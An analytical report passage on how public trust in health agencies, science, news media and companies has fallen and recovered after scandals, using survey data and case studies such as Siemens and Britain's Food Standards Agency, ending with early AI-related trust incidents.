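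Whether the second loss is warranted depends on the quality of the new advice. CIDRAP describes the changes to vaccine policy as unsupported by evidence, and the de Beaumont Foundation reports that only 38% of Americans in its poll with Harvard agreed that federal agencies had followed the best available science. If the advice has become less reliable, people are right to trust it less, and if trust returned to 77% with no change in how the agency makes decisions, it would be misplaced. But people may also stop believing the CDC where it is still reliable, such as in its warnings about outbreaks.

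### State agencies and family doctors

Some of the loss spread to other public bodies. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation found that in the same year that trust in the CDC fell by 27 points, trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% and in local ones from 82% to 70%. These departments did not choose the new federal leaders, but many people may not know which agency issues which advice, or they may have had complaints about their own state. The state and local declines were about half the size of the CDC's, and people still trusted these departments much more than the CDC.

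Americans' confidence in their own doctors held steady while their confidence in federal health agencies fell. In August 2026, 87% were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other main healthcare provider gave trustworthy information about public health, compared with 88% in September 2024, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). Over the same two years, confidence in the CDC fell from 72% to 61%, in the FDA from 73% to 59% and in the NIH from 74% to 61%. Nearly all of the decline came in 2025. Very high confidence fell more steeply, from 29% to 13% for the CDC.

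In December 2025, Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, was asked about falling trust in his agency. He suggested another explanation by citing a study in which trust in hospitals and doctors had also fallen, which implied that Americans were losing faith in medicine generally. The study's data, from the COVID States Project, covered the pandemic but ended in January 2024, so the study could not explain a fall in 2025.

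It also counted only people who trusted hospitals and doctors "a lot". A re-analysis by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that this group shrank by 22 points before 2023, while the share with at least some trust fell by only 6. Most of those who left the group had moved down one step on the scale. For the CDC, both measures fell by about 19 points, so many people had moved from trust to distrust.

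Trust in a particular doctor is also easier to maintain than trust in the profession, because people can leave a doctor they dislike and keep seeing a good one. The Annenberg question was about "your" doctor, while the COVID States question was about hospitals and doctors in general. About 5% of people in the Annenberg surveys had no regular provider, so they could not be counted as confident.

### Trust in science outside the United States

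Wellcome (2026), a British foundation that funds health research, surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries for its Global Monitor. In the 108 countries that took part in all three rounds, the share with at least some trust in science was 77% in 2018, 80% in 2020 and 72% in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in science ‘under pressure,’ global survey finds*. The share with a lot of trust in scientists rose from 34% to 43% and then fell to 32%, according to *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind*, by the vaccine alliance Gavi.

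These two measures give different impressions of the pandemic's effect. Strong trust in scientists fell by 11 points after 2020, but 9 of those points reversed the rise since 2018. Trust in science at any level fell by 8 points, which left it 5 points below its level before an earlier 3-point rise. In parts of Africa, trust did not rise during the pandemic and has declined since 2018.

Financial security is more prominent in the Global Monitor's findings on trust in science than in most American debates. Worldwide, 39% of people who said they lived comfortably trusted science a lot, compared with 20% of those struggling financially. Strong trust fell by eight points after 2018 in the struggling group and barely changed in the comfortable group. Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation told reporters that people had found Covid-19 vaccines hard to get and concluded that science did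 not serve them. Wellcome's Philippa Michael said the survey shows where trust has fallen but not why, so Gitau's account remains one plausible explanation.

A British study by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science points to a related cause. King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026), a news item about the study, reports that the political divide in trust is wider for climate researchers than for researchers in any other field. According to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), the study asked 4,262 UK adults to rate their trust in scientists out of ten; 63% gave a score of at least seven and only 5% gave three or less. Fewer people gave at least seven to climate scientists (54%), government scientists (42%) and scientists at private companies (34%).

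The study concluded that trust depends less on whether people think scientists are competent than on whether they think scientists are benevolent, in the sense of being on the side of people like them. Among people with high trust, 10% agreed that scientists care more about social and political causes than about scientific progress, compared with 40% of those with low trust. The survey asked everyone only once, so it cannot show which opinion came first, and people who already distrust scientists may readily agree with any criticism of them. If the conclusion is right, it limits how far an inquiry can restore trust. The inquiries into the climate e-mails could establish that the scientists had not falsified data, but they could not persuade sceptics that climate scientists shared their interests.

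### Why confidence has only partly returned

If the pandemic reversals caused the loss, trust should have fallen soon after them, in both parties, and most for the professions involved. The timing partly fits, since half of the fall in confidence in scientists came between November 2020 and December 2021. That period included the pause in vaccinations and the mistaken claim about transmission, but also a change of government and fights over vaccine mandates. Democrats also heard about the reversals but lost very little confidence.

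Pew asks separately about medical scientists, who were closer to the pandemic than physicists or geologists were. Confidence in them fell from 89% in April 2020 to 79% in October 2025, the same 10-point net loss as for scientists generally. Compared with 2016, however, confidence in medical scientists was down 5 points, while confidence in scientists generally was up 1 point. Pew asks only half its sample each question, so this difference is weak evidence that the pandemic particularly reduced confidence in medical scientists.

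Many people rally behind institutions in an emergency, and trust should then fall back to its usual level and stay there. Compared with that temporary peak, the recovery would look incomplete even if scientists had suffered no lasting loss of trust. American views of vaccines nearly fit this pattern. The share of adults who considered childhood vaccines very safe rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, then fell to 63% in 2025 and 57% in 2026. The last six-point drop came during the dispute over federal policy, so the temporary peak may not fully explain the decline.

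That explanation works less well for American confidence in scientists, which was already 86% in January 2019; the pandemic added only one point. Confidence had been 76% in 2016, and nobody can say whether that or the 2019 figure was the ordinary level. The high baseline therefore makes the 29% recovery share look worse than it might otherwise, but the pandemic did not create most of that baseline.

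Partisan sorting means that people's trust comes to line up with their party. This can happen because people adopt the views of their party's leaders, or because people who distrust scientists move to the party that shares their distrust. Movement between parties widens the gap between them without changing the national average, because nobody's opinion changes. The national average fell by 10 points between 2020 and 2025, so many people must have changed their minds.

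Sorting fits the figures better than the other explanations do, because it predicts large differences between the parties and sudden shifts when power changes hands. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell 22 points in under two years, and Democrats lost trust in the CDC within about a year of a Republican administration taking charge of it. Sorting can also work together with the reversals, because people with firm views interpret events to fit those views, as supporters of the German AfD did with failed replications. A Republican could see a change in mask advice as proof of dishonesty, while a Democrat could see it as scientists correcting themselves.

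Few Republicans have regained trust since their own side took over, though party loyalty alone would predict that they would. Their trust in the CDC's recommendations rose by only four points after the change of leadership, and their confidence in scientists was 66% in October 2024 and 65% a year later. Democrats turned against the CDC but not against science as a whole, and 90% still had confidence in scientists. Each party lost trust in an institution that seemed to have joined the other side, and the change of government alone has restored little of it.

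## Surveys of trust in the news after media scandals

Americans' trust in news organisations depends on party as much as their trust in the CDC does, and pollsters have tracked it for much longer. The US polling company Gallup first asked about trust in the mass media in 1972. A few famous scandals broke between two surveys that asked the same question, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

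### Invented stories at The New York Times

Jayson Blair, a reporter at The New York Times, resigned on 1 May 2003 after faking stories and plagiarising other journalists. Ten days later the paper published a 14,420-word account (CBS News, *New York Times And The Media, Five Years After The Blair Fiasco*). The top two editors stepped down about a month after Blair (PBS, 2005). A committee reported on the causes in July, and the paper created the post of public editor, or ombudsman (PBS, 2005).

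The share of Americans who told Gallup that news organisations "get the facts straight" fell from 39% in February 2003 to 36% less than three weeks after Blair resigned (Gillespie, 2003, *Public Remains Skeptical of News Media*). The margin of error was three points, so the fall could easily be chance, and the invasion of Iraq also came between the two polls. Any effect of the Blair scandal was small compared with earlier swings in the same measure, which rose from 40% in August 1988 to 54% in August 1989 and stood at 32% in December 2000, during the dispute over the presidential election in Florida.

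Only 34% of Americans told Gallup that they had followed the Blair story closely, and 39% had not followed it at all. Carroll Doherty of the Pew Research Center wrote in Nieman Reports that Blair "barely registered with the public". Many people also expected such behaviour already, and Doherty wrote that 58% of people surveyed in 2003 thought news organisations made up stories at least occasionally. People who already believe this learn little from one more invented story.

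Gallup asked about the news in general, so its results don't show what happened to trust in the Times itself. Pew Research Center's *News Audiences Increasingly Politicized*, a 2004 survey, found that 21% of people who could rate the Times believed all or most of what it printed, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison. It does give earlier figures for The Wall Street Journal, which had no part in the Blair affair. The Journal's rating fell from 33% in 2002 to 24% in 2004. Growing Republican distrust of the press explains this drop better than spillover from the scandal does, because the rating fell from 35% to 23% among Republicans and stayed at 29% among Democrats.

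### Phone hacking at the News of the World

In July 2011, The Guardian reported that the News of the World, a British Sunday tabloid, had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. Rupert Murdoch's company closed the paper within a week, and the government set up a public inquiry into press standards, led by Lord Justice Leveson. The company launched a Sunday edition of The Sun seven months later.

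A closed newspaper cannot win back its readers' trust, so recovery cannot be measured well for the outlet at fault. Any lasting damage would have to appear in what people thought of other papers. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has measured trust in its annual survey only since 2015, so the survey cannot provide a comparison.

### Invented reporting at Der Spiegel

On 19 December 2018, the German news magazine Der Spiegel disclosed that its prize-winning reporter Claas Relotius had been inventing people, places and documents for years. A freelance colleague, Juan Moreno, had uncovered the fraud but needed several weeks to convince the magazine. Fehrle reports in *The Relotius Scandal* that a commission checked all of Relotius's articles and found almost every one inaccurate or wholly invented, and that the magazine then required reporters to document their research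 more fully and set up an ombuds office to investigate doubts about published stories.

Fehrle, who sat on the commission, writes that the scandal did no lasting damage to Der Spiegel's credibility, but gives no figures. The best available evidence comes from a long-running study of media trust at the University of Mainz. The study surveyed 1,200 Germans in October and November 2018, just before the scandal broke (Jackob, Jakobs and colleagues, 2019, *Mainzer Langzeitstudie Medienvertrauen*). It surveyed another 1,200 about a year later (Jackob, Jakobs and colleagues, 2020, *Mainzer Langzeitstudie Medienvertrauen*).

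| | Autumn 2018 | Late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the media on important matters | 44% | 43% |
| Partly trust them | 34% | 29% |
| Distrust them | 22% | 28% |
| Trust national daily newspapers | 49% | 55% |
| Agree that the media systematically lie to the public | 16% | 18% |
| Disagree that the media systematically lie to the public | 51% | 58% |

Trust hardly changed, but distrust rose by six points, which is more than chance would normally produce. The Relotius scandal may have contributed, but distrust had already risen by five points in the year before it, and the share of people who rejected the idea that the media systematically lie also went up. People seem to have moved away from the middle in both directions, which one would not expect if news of a fraud had simply made them more suspicious.

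The study's categories covered newspapers and television but not news magazines, so it cannot test Fehrle's claim about Der Spiegel. It would also have missed a fall in trust that was reversed within eleven months.

Larger events changed Germans' trust in the media much more. *Stabiles Medienvertrauen auch in Zeiten politischer Umbrüche* (Fawzi, Ziegele et al., 2025) reports that this trust rose to 56% during the Covid-19 pandemic, fell back to 44% by 2023 and stood at 47% in 2024. Trust in public television, by contrast, fell from 67% in 2019 to 61% in 2024, its lowest level in the study. The researchers suggest that political attacks and scandals inside some regional broadcasters may be responsible, but they did not test either explanation.

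### The BBC's edit of a Trump speech

In October 2024, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast an edited version of the speech Donald Trump gave on 6 January 2021, before his supporters attacked the US Capitol. The BBC later acknowledged that the edit gave a misleading impression. Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026) reports that BBC News executives learned of the problem in February 2025 and did nothing, largely because nobody had complained. That November, someone leaked an internal memo about it to *The Daily Telegraph*. The director general, Tim Davie, and the head of BBC News, Deborah Turness, resigned. The BBC said it regretted the edit but is contesting Trump's $10 billion lawsuit.

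The Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 Britons in early 2026, around three months after the resignations. Overall trust in news had fallen five points in a year, to 30%, but trust in individual brands had changed little, and the BBC was still among the most trusted. If the scandal had caused the overall fall, trust in the BBC should have fallen at least as much, so the institute suggests that other factors were at work.

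A modest loss of trust could still have gone unnoticed, because a viewer who lowered the BBC's score from 9 to 6 out of 10 would still count as trusting it. Ofcom, the British media regulator, found that 68% of regular viewers of BBC television news rated it highly for trust and 70% for accuracy, according to the broadcasting trade publication IBC. These figures cannot show such a loss, because Ofcom collected them in May 2025, before the resignations, though it published them afterwards. Even a later survey of regular viewers would miss people who had stopped watching because of the scandal.

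Americans' opinion of the BBC changed more. Among those who had heard of it, the share who trusted it fell from 52% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, according to NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands’ trust levels* (2026), although the label in the survey also changed from "BBC" to "BBC News". YouGov (2026) measures net trust, the share of people who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. Net trust in the BBC fell seven points in the US, compared with an average of three for all outlets, and fell among both Democrats and Republicans.

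Familiarity may explain the difference between the countries. IBC reports that 83% of British adults use BBC services every week, so most can judge the BBC on more than the scandal, while for many Americans the scandal may have been the main thing they heard about the BBC that year. But several American outlets lost more trust than the BBC did. In YouGov's survey, net trust in CBS fell by 32 points among Democrats. YouGov does not explain this fall, but CBS News got new owners and a new editor-in-chief in 2025, and many liberals thought the network was moving towards Trump. Democrats' trust in the CDC also fell sharply after a change of leadership.

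### Fifty years of American surveys

Gallup asks Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* (2025). The next reading, in 1997, was 53%. Trust then stayed just above 50% until 2004, when it dropped to 44%. It rebounded to 50% in 2005 but has not risen above 47% since (Gallup). It was 28% in September 2025 and 33% a year later.

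The 2004 dip is the one in the series most likely to have been caused by a scandal. That September, CBS broadcast a report about President George W. Bush's military service that relied on documents it could not authenticate. But Bush was also running for reelection, and the campaign may also have lowered trust, which mostly recovered within a year.

The series has no readings between the 1970s and 1997, so it cannot show when its first large fall happened. Doherty cites the General Social Survey, in which the share of Americans with at least some confidence in the press fell from 74% in 1990 to 58% a decade later. Confidence in other institutions remained stable over that period.

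As with the CDC, the level of trust depends greatly on the question. In September 2026, 33% of Americans expressed trust in the news in Gallup's poll, while 62% told Pew that they had at least some trust in information from national news organisations. Three months earlier, only 17% had told Gallup (2026) that they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in newspapers.

### Recovery without reform

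The rise from 28% to 33% came mainly from Republicans, according to *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026). *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Republican trust rose from 8% to 22% in one year, while Democratic trust slipped from 51% to 50%. Republican trust had not been that high since 2015. The 14-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, which would rarely produce a change of more than about six points even if each poll included only 300 Republicans.

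Part of the jump is a rebound from an unusually low reading. Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025) reports that Republicans' trust had fallen six points in the three years to 2025, which puts it at 14% in 2022. Measured from 2022, the gain is eight points. Other surveys, including the one in Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026), found smaller gains or none.

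| Survey | Period | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, citing Gallup: trust in the mass media | September 2025 to September 2026 | 8% to 22% | 51% to 50% |
| Pew Research Center: trust in information from national news organisations | September 2025 to September 2026 | 44% to 50% | 69% to 73% |
| YouGov: average net trust in named outlets | 2025 to May 2026 | −1 to −6 | +31 to +25 |

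YouGov finished its survey more than three months before Gallup's, so Republican opinion may have changed over the summer. The questions also differ, and a Republican may think better of "the media" because of Fox News or a favourite podcast while still distrusting most of the outlets on YouGov's list. Either way, the rise of about six points in Pew's larger survey is probably a safer estimate of the change than Gallup's fourteen.

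Better journalism is an unlikely cause. Democrats follow the news too, and in Gallup's survey they noticed no improvement. The Food Testing Office example also suggests that a single year without scandal should barely affect confidence. Another explanation is that Republicans had a president from their own party, and some outlets had changed in ways they probably liked. Pew's earlier figures fit this explanation, since Republicans' trust in national news rose from 40% in September 2024 to 53% in March 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. But it had fallen to 44% by September 2025, so having their party in power did not raise their trust steadily.

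Democrats had a similar surge a few years earlier. Overall trust rose from a low of 32% during the 2016 election campaign to 45% in 2018 (Gallup's *Americans’ Trust in Mass Media Edges Down to 41%*). Over those two years, when Trump was attacking journalists as enemies of the people, Democrats' trust rose from 51% to 76%, while Republicans' trust remained at 21% or less. Democrats had probably come to see the press as an ally against the president. By 2025 their trust was back at 51%.

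If trust can rise this far without evidence of better reporting, a return to an old level does not show that an institution has repaired itself. A newspaper that tightened its fact-checking in 2025 might have taken credit for the change in its Republican readers' opinions, even though one that cut its fact-checkers would have seen much the same change. Such gains are also easy to lose. Gallup finished its interviews on 17 September 2026, a few days before the White House banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico, and a dispute like that could widen the partisan gap in trust again.

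### Falling trust in many countries at once

In early 2026, 37% of people across the 48 countries and territories in the Reuters Institute's survey said they trusted most news most of the time, down three points from 2025 and the lowest figure since the series began. The institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026) reports that trust fell in 29 of the 48, and by at least five points in 19. The largest falls were in the Philippines (10 points) and Ireland (9).

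Trust in the news varies widely by country. It was 17% in Hungary and 18% in Greece (iMEdD, 2026), 25% in the United States and 30% in Britain. Leibniz-HBI's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026) reports that it was stable at 46% in Germany. Germany had one of the worst fabrication scandals of recent decades and still has far more trust in news than the US, so the number or size of scandals is a poor predictor of a country's level of trust.

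Nineteen countries are unlikely to have had serious media scandals in the same year, so a shared cause is more plausible. One may be the way people find news. Social media and video networks are now the main source of news for 30% of people, up from 22% five years earlier, and people trust the news they find there less. In most countries, trust in most individual news brands has held up. In the Philippines, trust in most brands changed by about three points at most, while trust in news generally fell by ten (VERA Files' *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*, 2026).

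General trust can therefore fall even if no outlet becomes less trusted, because people are judging a different mixture of news. Suppose people trust half of what they get from established outlets and a fifth of what they get from platforms. If platforms' share of their news rises from 22% to 30%, overall trust falls from 43.4% to 41%. A loss of 2.4 points over five years is noticeable, but much too small to explain a fall of five or ten points in a single year. Dissatisfaction with particular stories may account for some of the rest. For example, the share of people who thought the media were covering immigration badly was 11 points higher than the share who thought they were covering it well.

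### Many scandals or deeper causes

One explanation for the long American decline is that each scandal permanently lowered trust a little. The four cases above do not rule this out. If every scandal lowered trust by one point, an ordinary poll would not detect any single loss, but forty scandals would lower trust from 70% to 30%.

The later rebounds are harder to reconcile with permanent damage. Democrats' trust was higher in 2018 than at any other time since 1997, although they had lived through the same scandals as everyone else. Permanent damage also does not fit well with the differences by age, because older Americans have seen more scandals but trust the media most. In Gallup's surveys from 2023 to 2025, 43% of people aged 65 and over trusted the media, compared with at most 28% in any younger group. In the early 2000s, trust was just above 50% in all age groups. In Germany, trust is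 higher among young people, at 64% for those under 30 and 38% for those over 70, so growing up with social media does not inevitably make people distrust the news.

Doherty attributes the decline up to 2005 more to politics and competition. The share of Americans who gave their own daily newspaper a low credibility rating rose from 16% in 1985 to 45% in 2004, though few local papers had a scandal like Blair's. Over roughly the same period, media companies merged and cut their news budgets, and cable channels filled their evenings with shouting matches. After 2000, Republicans also came to distrust most individual outlets much more than Democrats did. Doherty interpreted trends without testing causes, so this evidence cannot show how much each change contributed.

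The second explanation fits the partisan swings and the simultaneous falls in many countries better than the first. But it also includes some of journalists' own conduct. Doherty mentions the coverage of O. J. Simpson's trial and of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. The share of Americans who called the press immoral rose from 13% in 1985 to 32% in 2003. People may have reacted less to rare frauds than to sensational or one-sided reporting that they saw every day. If so, part of the loss of trust was warranted.

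The *Panorama* edit attracted almost no attention for a year. It became a crisis only after a newspaper published the leaked memo and the White House joined the criticism. Politicians who want their supporters to distrust the press can cite a real error for years, even to people who never saw the programme.

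## Case studies of organisations that reformed after a scandal

A poll can show that trust in an organisation rose, but not what its managers did in the meantime. Researchers who write case studies use newspaper archives, official records and interviews to reconstruct who resigned, when an investigation began, which rules changed and how employees reacted. They can then check whether trust returned before or after a particular reform.

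### Britain's food regulator after BSE

British ministers insisted for years that beef was safe to eat despite bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. In March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, and a public inquiry later criticised its lack of openness. The government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, six months before the inquiry published its findings. Gillespie and Dietz recommend instead that an organisation investigate first and then reform whatever it found at fault.

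In the FSA's first annual survey, 52% of consumers were not confident in food safety measures, according to Just Food. The agency's chairman, Sir John Krebs, called this level of confidence unacceptably low. Hansard (2002) cites a survey published in February 2002 in which 71% of consumers had heard of the FSA and about 80% of those trusted it. These figures do not show a rise, because the first survey asked about safety measures in general and the second asked about the agency. The old ministry had run no comparable surveys, so nobody can calculate what share of the lost trust was recovered.

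A regular survey that the FSA began in 2001 provides better evidence of improvement. *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (Atkinson, 2010) reports that confidence in all the organisations that protect food safety rose fairly steadily, reaching 59% in March 2010. By then, 63% were confident in the FSA's own role. But only 50% of people who had heard of the agency rated it as an organisation they could trust. That figure had been 44% three months earlier, and Atkinson thought the wording, order and answer scale of the questions probably explained the change.

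Recent figures differ just as much. The Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2 Wave 11 Key Findings* reports that 79% of people who knew something about the agency trusted it in 2025. The agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026) puts the share between 60% and 64% from April to June 2026.

The share of people concerned about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002, according to FeedNavigator's *Is food safety less of a worry now?* (2003). Atkinson puts it at 16% in March 2010, although the surveys differed. The disease had almost disappeared from British cattle by then, so people had good reason to worry less, regardless of who regulated their food. Concern about food poisoning also fell, from 61% in 2001 to 32% in 2012, according to Food Safety News' *Food safety less of a concern in UK now than decade ago* (2012).

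Some of the change may have come from younger generations replacing older ones. In March 2010, only 5% of people aged 16 to 25, who were children in 1996, were concerned about BSE, compared with 21% of those aged 50 to 65. But the younger group was much less concerned about genetically modified food too (7% against 26%), so they may have worried less about food in general.

Britain was the source of the BSE crisis but later had the highest reported trust in food safety. Wales, Harvey and Warde (2006), in *Recuperating from BSE*, give the new agency only part of the credit. They argue that the reform coincided with supermarkets' growing control over the supply chain, and that the two together gave people a new basis for trust. If shoppers were mainly relying on their supermarket's checks, confidence might have risen even under the old ministry.

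Trust in the Food Standards Agency (FSA) also depends on events outside its control. *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, which the agency produced with the polling company Ipsos, reports that trust in the FSA fell between late 2022 and mid-2023, when trust in government was also falling. Trust in the FSA has since risen again. Consumers have little choice but to trust the food system, according to the report, because they have to eat. Food sales therefore cannot show whether people trust the regulator.

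### Siemens after the bribery raids

The German engineering company Siemens had a reputation for integrity when police raided its headquarters in November 2006. A year earlier, an ethical investment research service had named it a best-practice model for its anti-corruption programmes. After the raid, investigators uncovered more than €2.3 billion in suspicious payments and found that Siemens had been bribing officials for over three decades. Because the earlier trust had been misplaced, restoring it would not by itself have been a success.

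*Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations* (Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer, 2015) lists 43 steps the company took in response. The table shows the main ones.

| Date | What Siemens did |
|---|---|
| November 2006 | Appointed an ombudsman and tightened its internal guidelines |
| December 2006 | Began an independent investigation of its controls |
| April–May 2007 | Replaced its chairman and chief executive |
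| May 2007 | Set up a compliance department of almost 900 people |
| July 2007 | Opened a hotline for whistleblowers |
| September 2007 | Issued a ten-page guideline on gifts and invitations |
| November 2007 | Offered an amnesty to most employees who came forward |
| January 2008 | Took action against about 500 employees |
| December 2008 | Pleaded guilty in the United States and accepted an outside monitor |
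| July 2008 – January 2012 | Simplified, relaxed or adapted its rules seven times |

To measure trust, Eberl and colleagues selected 458 articles published in eight newspapers and magazines between 2004 and 2012, and coded statements of trust and distrust by employees and by outsiders such as shareholders. They checked the results against the staff newsletter, earlier studies and a few interviews.

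Outsiders mostly expressed distrust until 2008, about two years after the raids on Siemens, when positive statements began to outnumber negative ones. In 2009, Siemens received the top score for compliance and risk management in the Dow Jones Sustainability World Index. Newspapers also stopped reporting distrust among employees after mid-2008, but they reported few expressions of trust in its place, and most of those came from senior managers.

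Employees had not considered integrity the company's main problem, and many objected to the new rules. The works council, which represents staff, called them "totally impracticable", and one journalist wondered whether employees could still have coffee with a business partner without coming under suspicion.

Eberl and colleagues argue that the same rules produced both reactions. Shareholders see a strict rule as a sign that the company intends to behave honestly. Employees have to apply the rule to unforeseen situations, and can sometimes serve its purpose only by breaking it. If managers punish every breach, employees must either risk their jobs or let customers down. The researchers conclude that a company also needs shared norms, so that staff know which exceptions are acceptable.

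This explanation is plausible, but newspaper quotations are a poor measure of what employees think. Reporters have more reason to quote complaints from a works council than praise from satisfied employees, so the shortage of positive statements may reflect what makes news. Siemens also took 26 of the 43 steps within about a year of the raids, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which reform won outsiders over. Strictness may have mattered less than the study suggests, because outsiders continued to praise the company even though every change to the rules from July 2008 onwards made them simpler, looser or better suited to local conditions.

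### A utility that manipulated its data

In 2014, Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey published a case study of a British water utility that paid compensation and fines after manipulating its data. According to Eberl and colleagues, the study concluded that an organisation must change its culture as well as its rules to repair trust. The Siemens case supports this, since employees resented rules that the company introduced faster than it could establish new habits.

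Researchers have to ask people directly whether they trusted the utility after its misconduct, because the compensation and fines show only what it paid. The number of customers it kept wouldn't show this either, since British households can't choose their water supplier. Like the FSA, the utility could have continued to serve the public for years without regaining people's trust.

### What investors relied on after false accounts

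Investors can easily sell their shares, so their decisions are a measure of reliance. David Gomulya and Yuri Mishina studied companies that had restated their earnings, which means correcting profits they had already published. Some of these companies had lied about their performance.

Before a restatement, investors valued a company largely by its earnings per share, which is its profit divided by the number of shares. Afterwards, they gave more weight to book value, which is what the company owns minus what it owes, according to its accounts. Book value is a poorer guide to current performance than earnings per share, but it is harder to manipulate. After a company replaced its chief executive or finance chief, investors tended to go back to earnings per share.

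Investors who lost trust thus changed which evidence they relied on, even when they continued to follow the company. A survey of whether they trusted it could miss this change. This change also means an organisation with a damaged reputation may gain little from announcements that used to impress people, and more from evidence it could not easily have manipulated.

Mishina suggests that a new chief executive reassures investors because an outsider would be reluctant to risk a good reputation on a company that had not changed. But he also describes the chief executive's role as largely symbolic. Investors usually can't see whether the accounting has improved, and if the new leader has changed nothing, they are wrong to rely on reported earnings again. Companies that replace their leaders may make other reforms at the same time, which could account for some of the effect.

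### How rarely researchers measure repair

Very few public health researchers have measured how trust recovers. *Trust, trust repair, and public health* (Kalulu, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found 194 quantitative studies on trust and public health published between January 1990 and May 2023. Most were about whether trust affects behaviour, such as vaccination. Only 40 were about what affects trust, and of those, two dealt with repairing it and one with maintaining it.

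Even those 40 studies were mostly unsuited to measuring recovery. In 78% of them, researchers collected data at only one point in time, so they could not observe trust falling and rising again. About two-thirds used questions that nobody had validated as measures of trust.

The review understates how much has been written about repairing trust, because Kalulu and colleagues excluded qualitative studies and anything not in English. They would also have excluded studies of vaccination after a scare that recorded uptake but not trust. But an earlier review that included case studies and discussions found that they generally contained no measurements of trust. Health agencies can therefore find plenty of advice on repairing trust, but almost none of it has been tested.

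### Cases chosen because they succeeded

Most advice on restoring trust is similar. DCU Business School's *Five Key Steps for Restoring Trust in the Public Sector*, a summary of a 2025 book chapter by Gillespie and Daly, recommends a prompt first response, an investigation, amends, reform and transparency. Case studies usually add that the organisation should replace its leaders and accept outside checks.

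The main objection to these case studies is that researchers tend to choose organisations that survived. Eberl and colleagues chose Siemens partly because other companies now regard it as an example of how to deal with bribery. Studying only successes can make a useless reform look essential. Suppose 100 organisations have a scandal, 80 of them reform, and 30% recover whether they reform or not. A researcher who studied only the 30 that recovered would find that 24 had reformed, and might wrongly credit the reforms for the recovery.

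| | Reformed | Did not reform | Share that reformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Did not recover | 56 | 14 | 80% |

Suppose 100 organisations have a scandal and 30 recover, and that 80% of those that recovered and 80% of those that did not had reformed. A researcher who studies only the 30 that recovered may conclude that reform is the key to recovery. The other 70 are easy to overlook, because nobody writes admiring case studies about them and some no longer exist.

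The organisations described here had reasons to survive besides their reforms. The FSA is a government department, the utility had customers who could not leave, and Siemens was large enough to absorb a scandal that cost it about $2.5 billion. A single case also cannot show what would have happened without the reforms. Outsiders might have regained trust in Siemens once press coverage faded, just as Danish vaccination rates may have begun to recover before the campaign credited with raising them.

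Of the usual advice, replacing leaders has the strongest support, because the evidence comes from many companies and from investors' behaviour. There is reasonable evidence that stricter rules reassure outsiders but can alienate the staff who have to follow them.

The case for admitting fault is weaker. Siemens pleaded guilty only in December 2008, when outsiders were already starting to trust it again. Its chairman and its chief executive, who both resigned in 2007, had denied knowing about the bribes. Experiments have found that denial can work better than apology after an accusation of dishonesty. DCU Business School acknowledges this but warns that people may treat a denial as a second offence.

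The cases provide little evidence on whether independent investigations and outside checks restore trust. The FSA opened before the BSE inquiry reported, and Siemens began its investigation alongside many other measures. Siemens's outside monitor, a former German finance minister, was appointed too late to have caused the first signs of recovery, although he later praised the company's anti-corruption programme as an international benchmark. In theory, outside checks should be among the most useful reforms, because a passed audit is much stronger evidence of good conduct than a year without scandal. They can also uncover continuing misconduct, so they are valuable even when they don't raise trust.

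Researchers could test the advice better by following every organisation that had a scandal in a given industry, including those that collapsed, and comparing the ones that adopted a reform with similar ones that did not. The restatement study comes closest to this. Public agencies are harder to compare because each country usually has only one food regulator or public health agency, and a government that reforms it often changes its leaders, powers and budget at the same time.

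## What AI has done to trust so far, and what is forecast

Siemens lost trust in a familiar way: an organisation did something wrong and the public found out. AI can cause scandals like that, but it can also affect trust when no institution has misbehaved. Four kinds of damage need different evidence:

- Institutions publish false material because their staff used AI carelessly.
- Fakes become so common that people doubt real evidence.
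- AI systems get things wrong and lose credibility as sources.
- People trust AI systems more than they deserve.

A survey would record excessive trust in AI as high trust, not as damage. The harm is that people come to believe false things, and perhaps that they suddenly lose trust when they discover the mistakes.

### Careless use by institutions

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. A freelance writer had compiled it with AI for a company that supplies newspaper supplements, and nobody had checked it. Five months later, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited studies that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

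Both cases look more like negligence than fraud, so by the reasoning in the Food Testing Office example, they should do less lasting harm than Jayson Blair's fabrications. But readers who assumed a person had done the work may feel deceived as well as badly served. The cases are also too small to show up in national polls, where even the Blair scandal barely did.

An experiment by Toff and Simon (2023) gives a better idea of how people react to the use of AI itself. Participants read news articles written by AI. On average, they trusted news less when a label disclosed this, although they did not consider the articles less accurate or less fair. The loss was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the article listed its sources.

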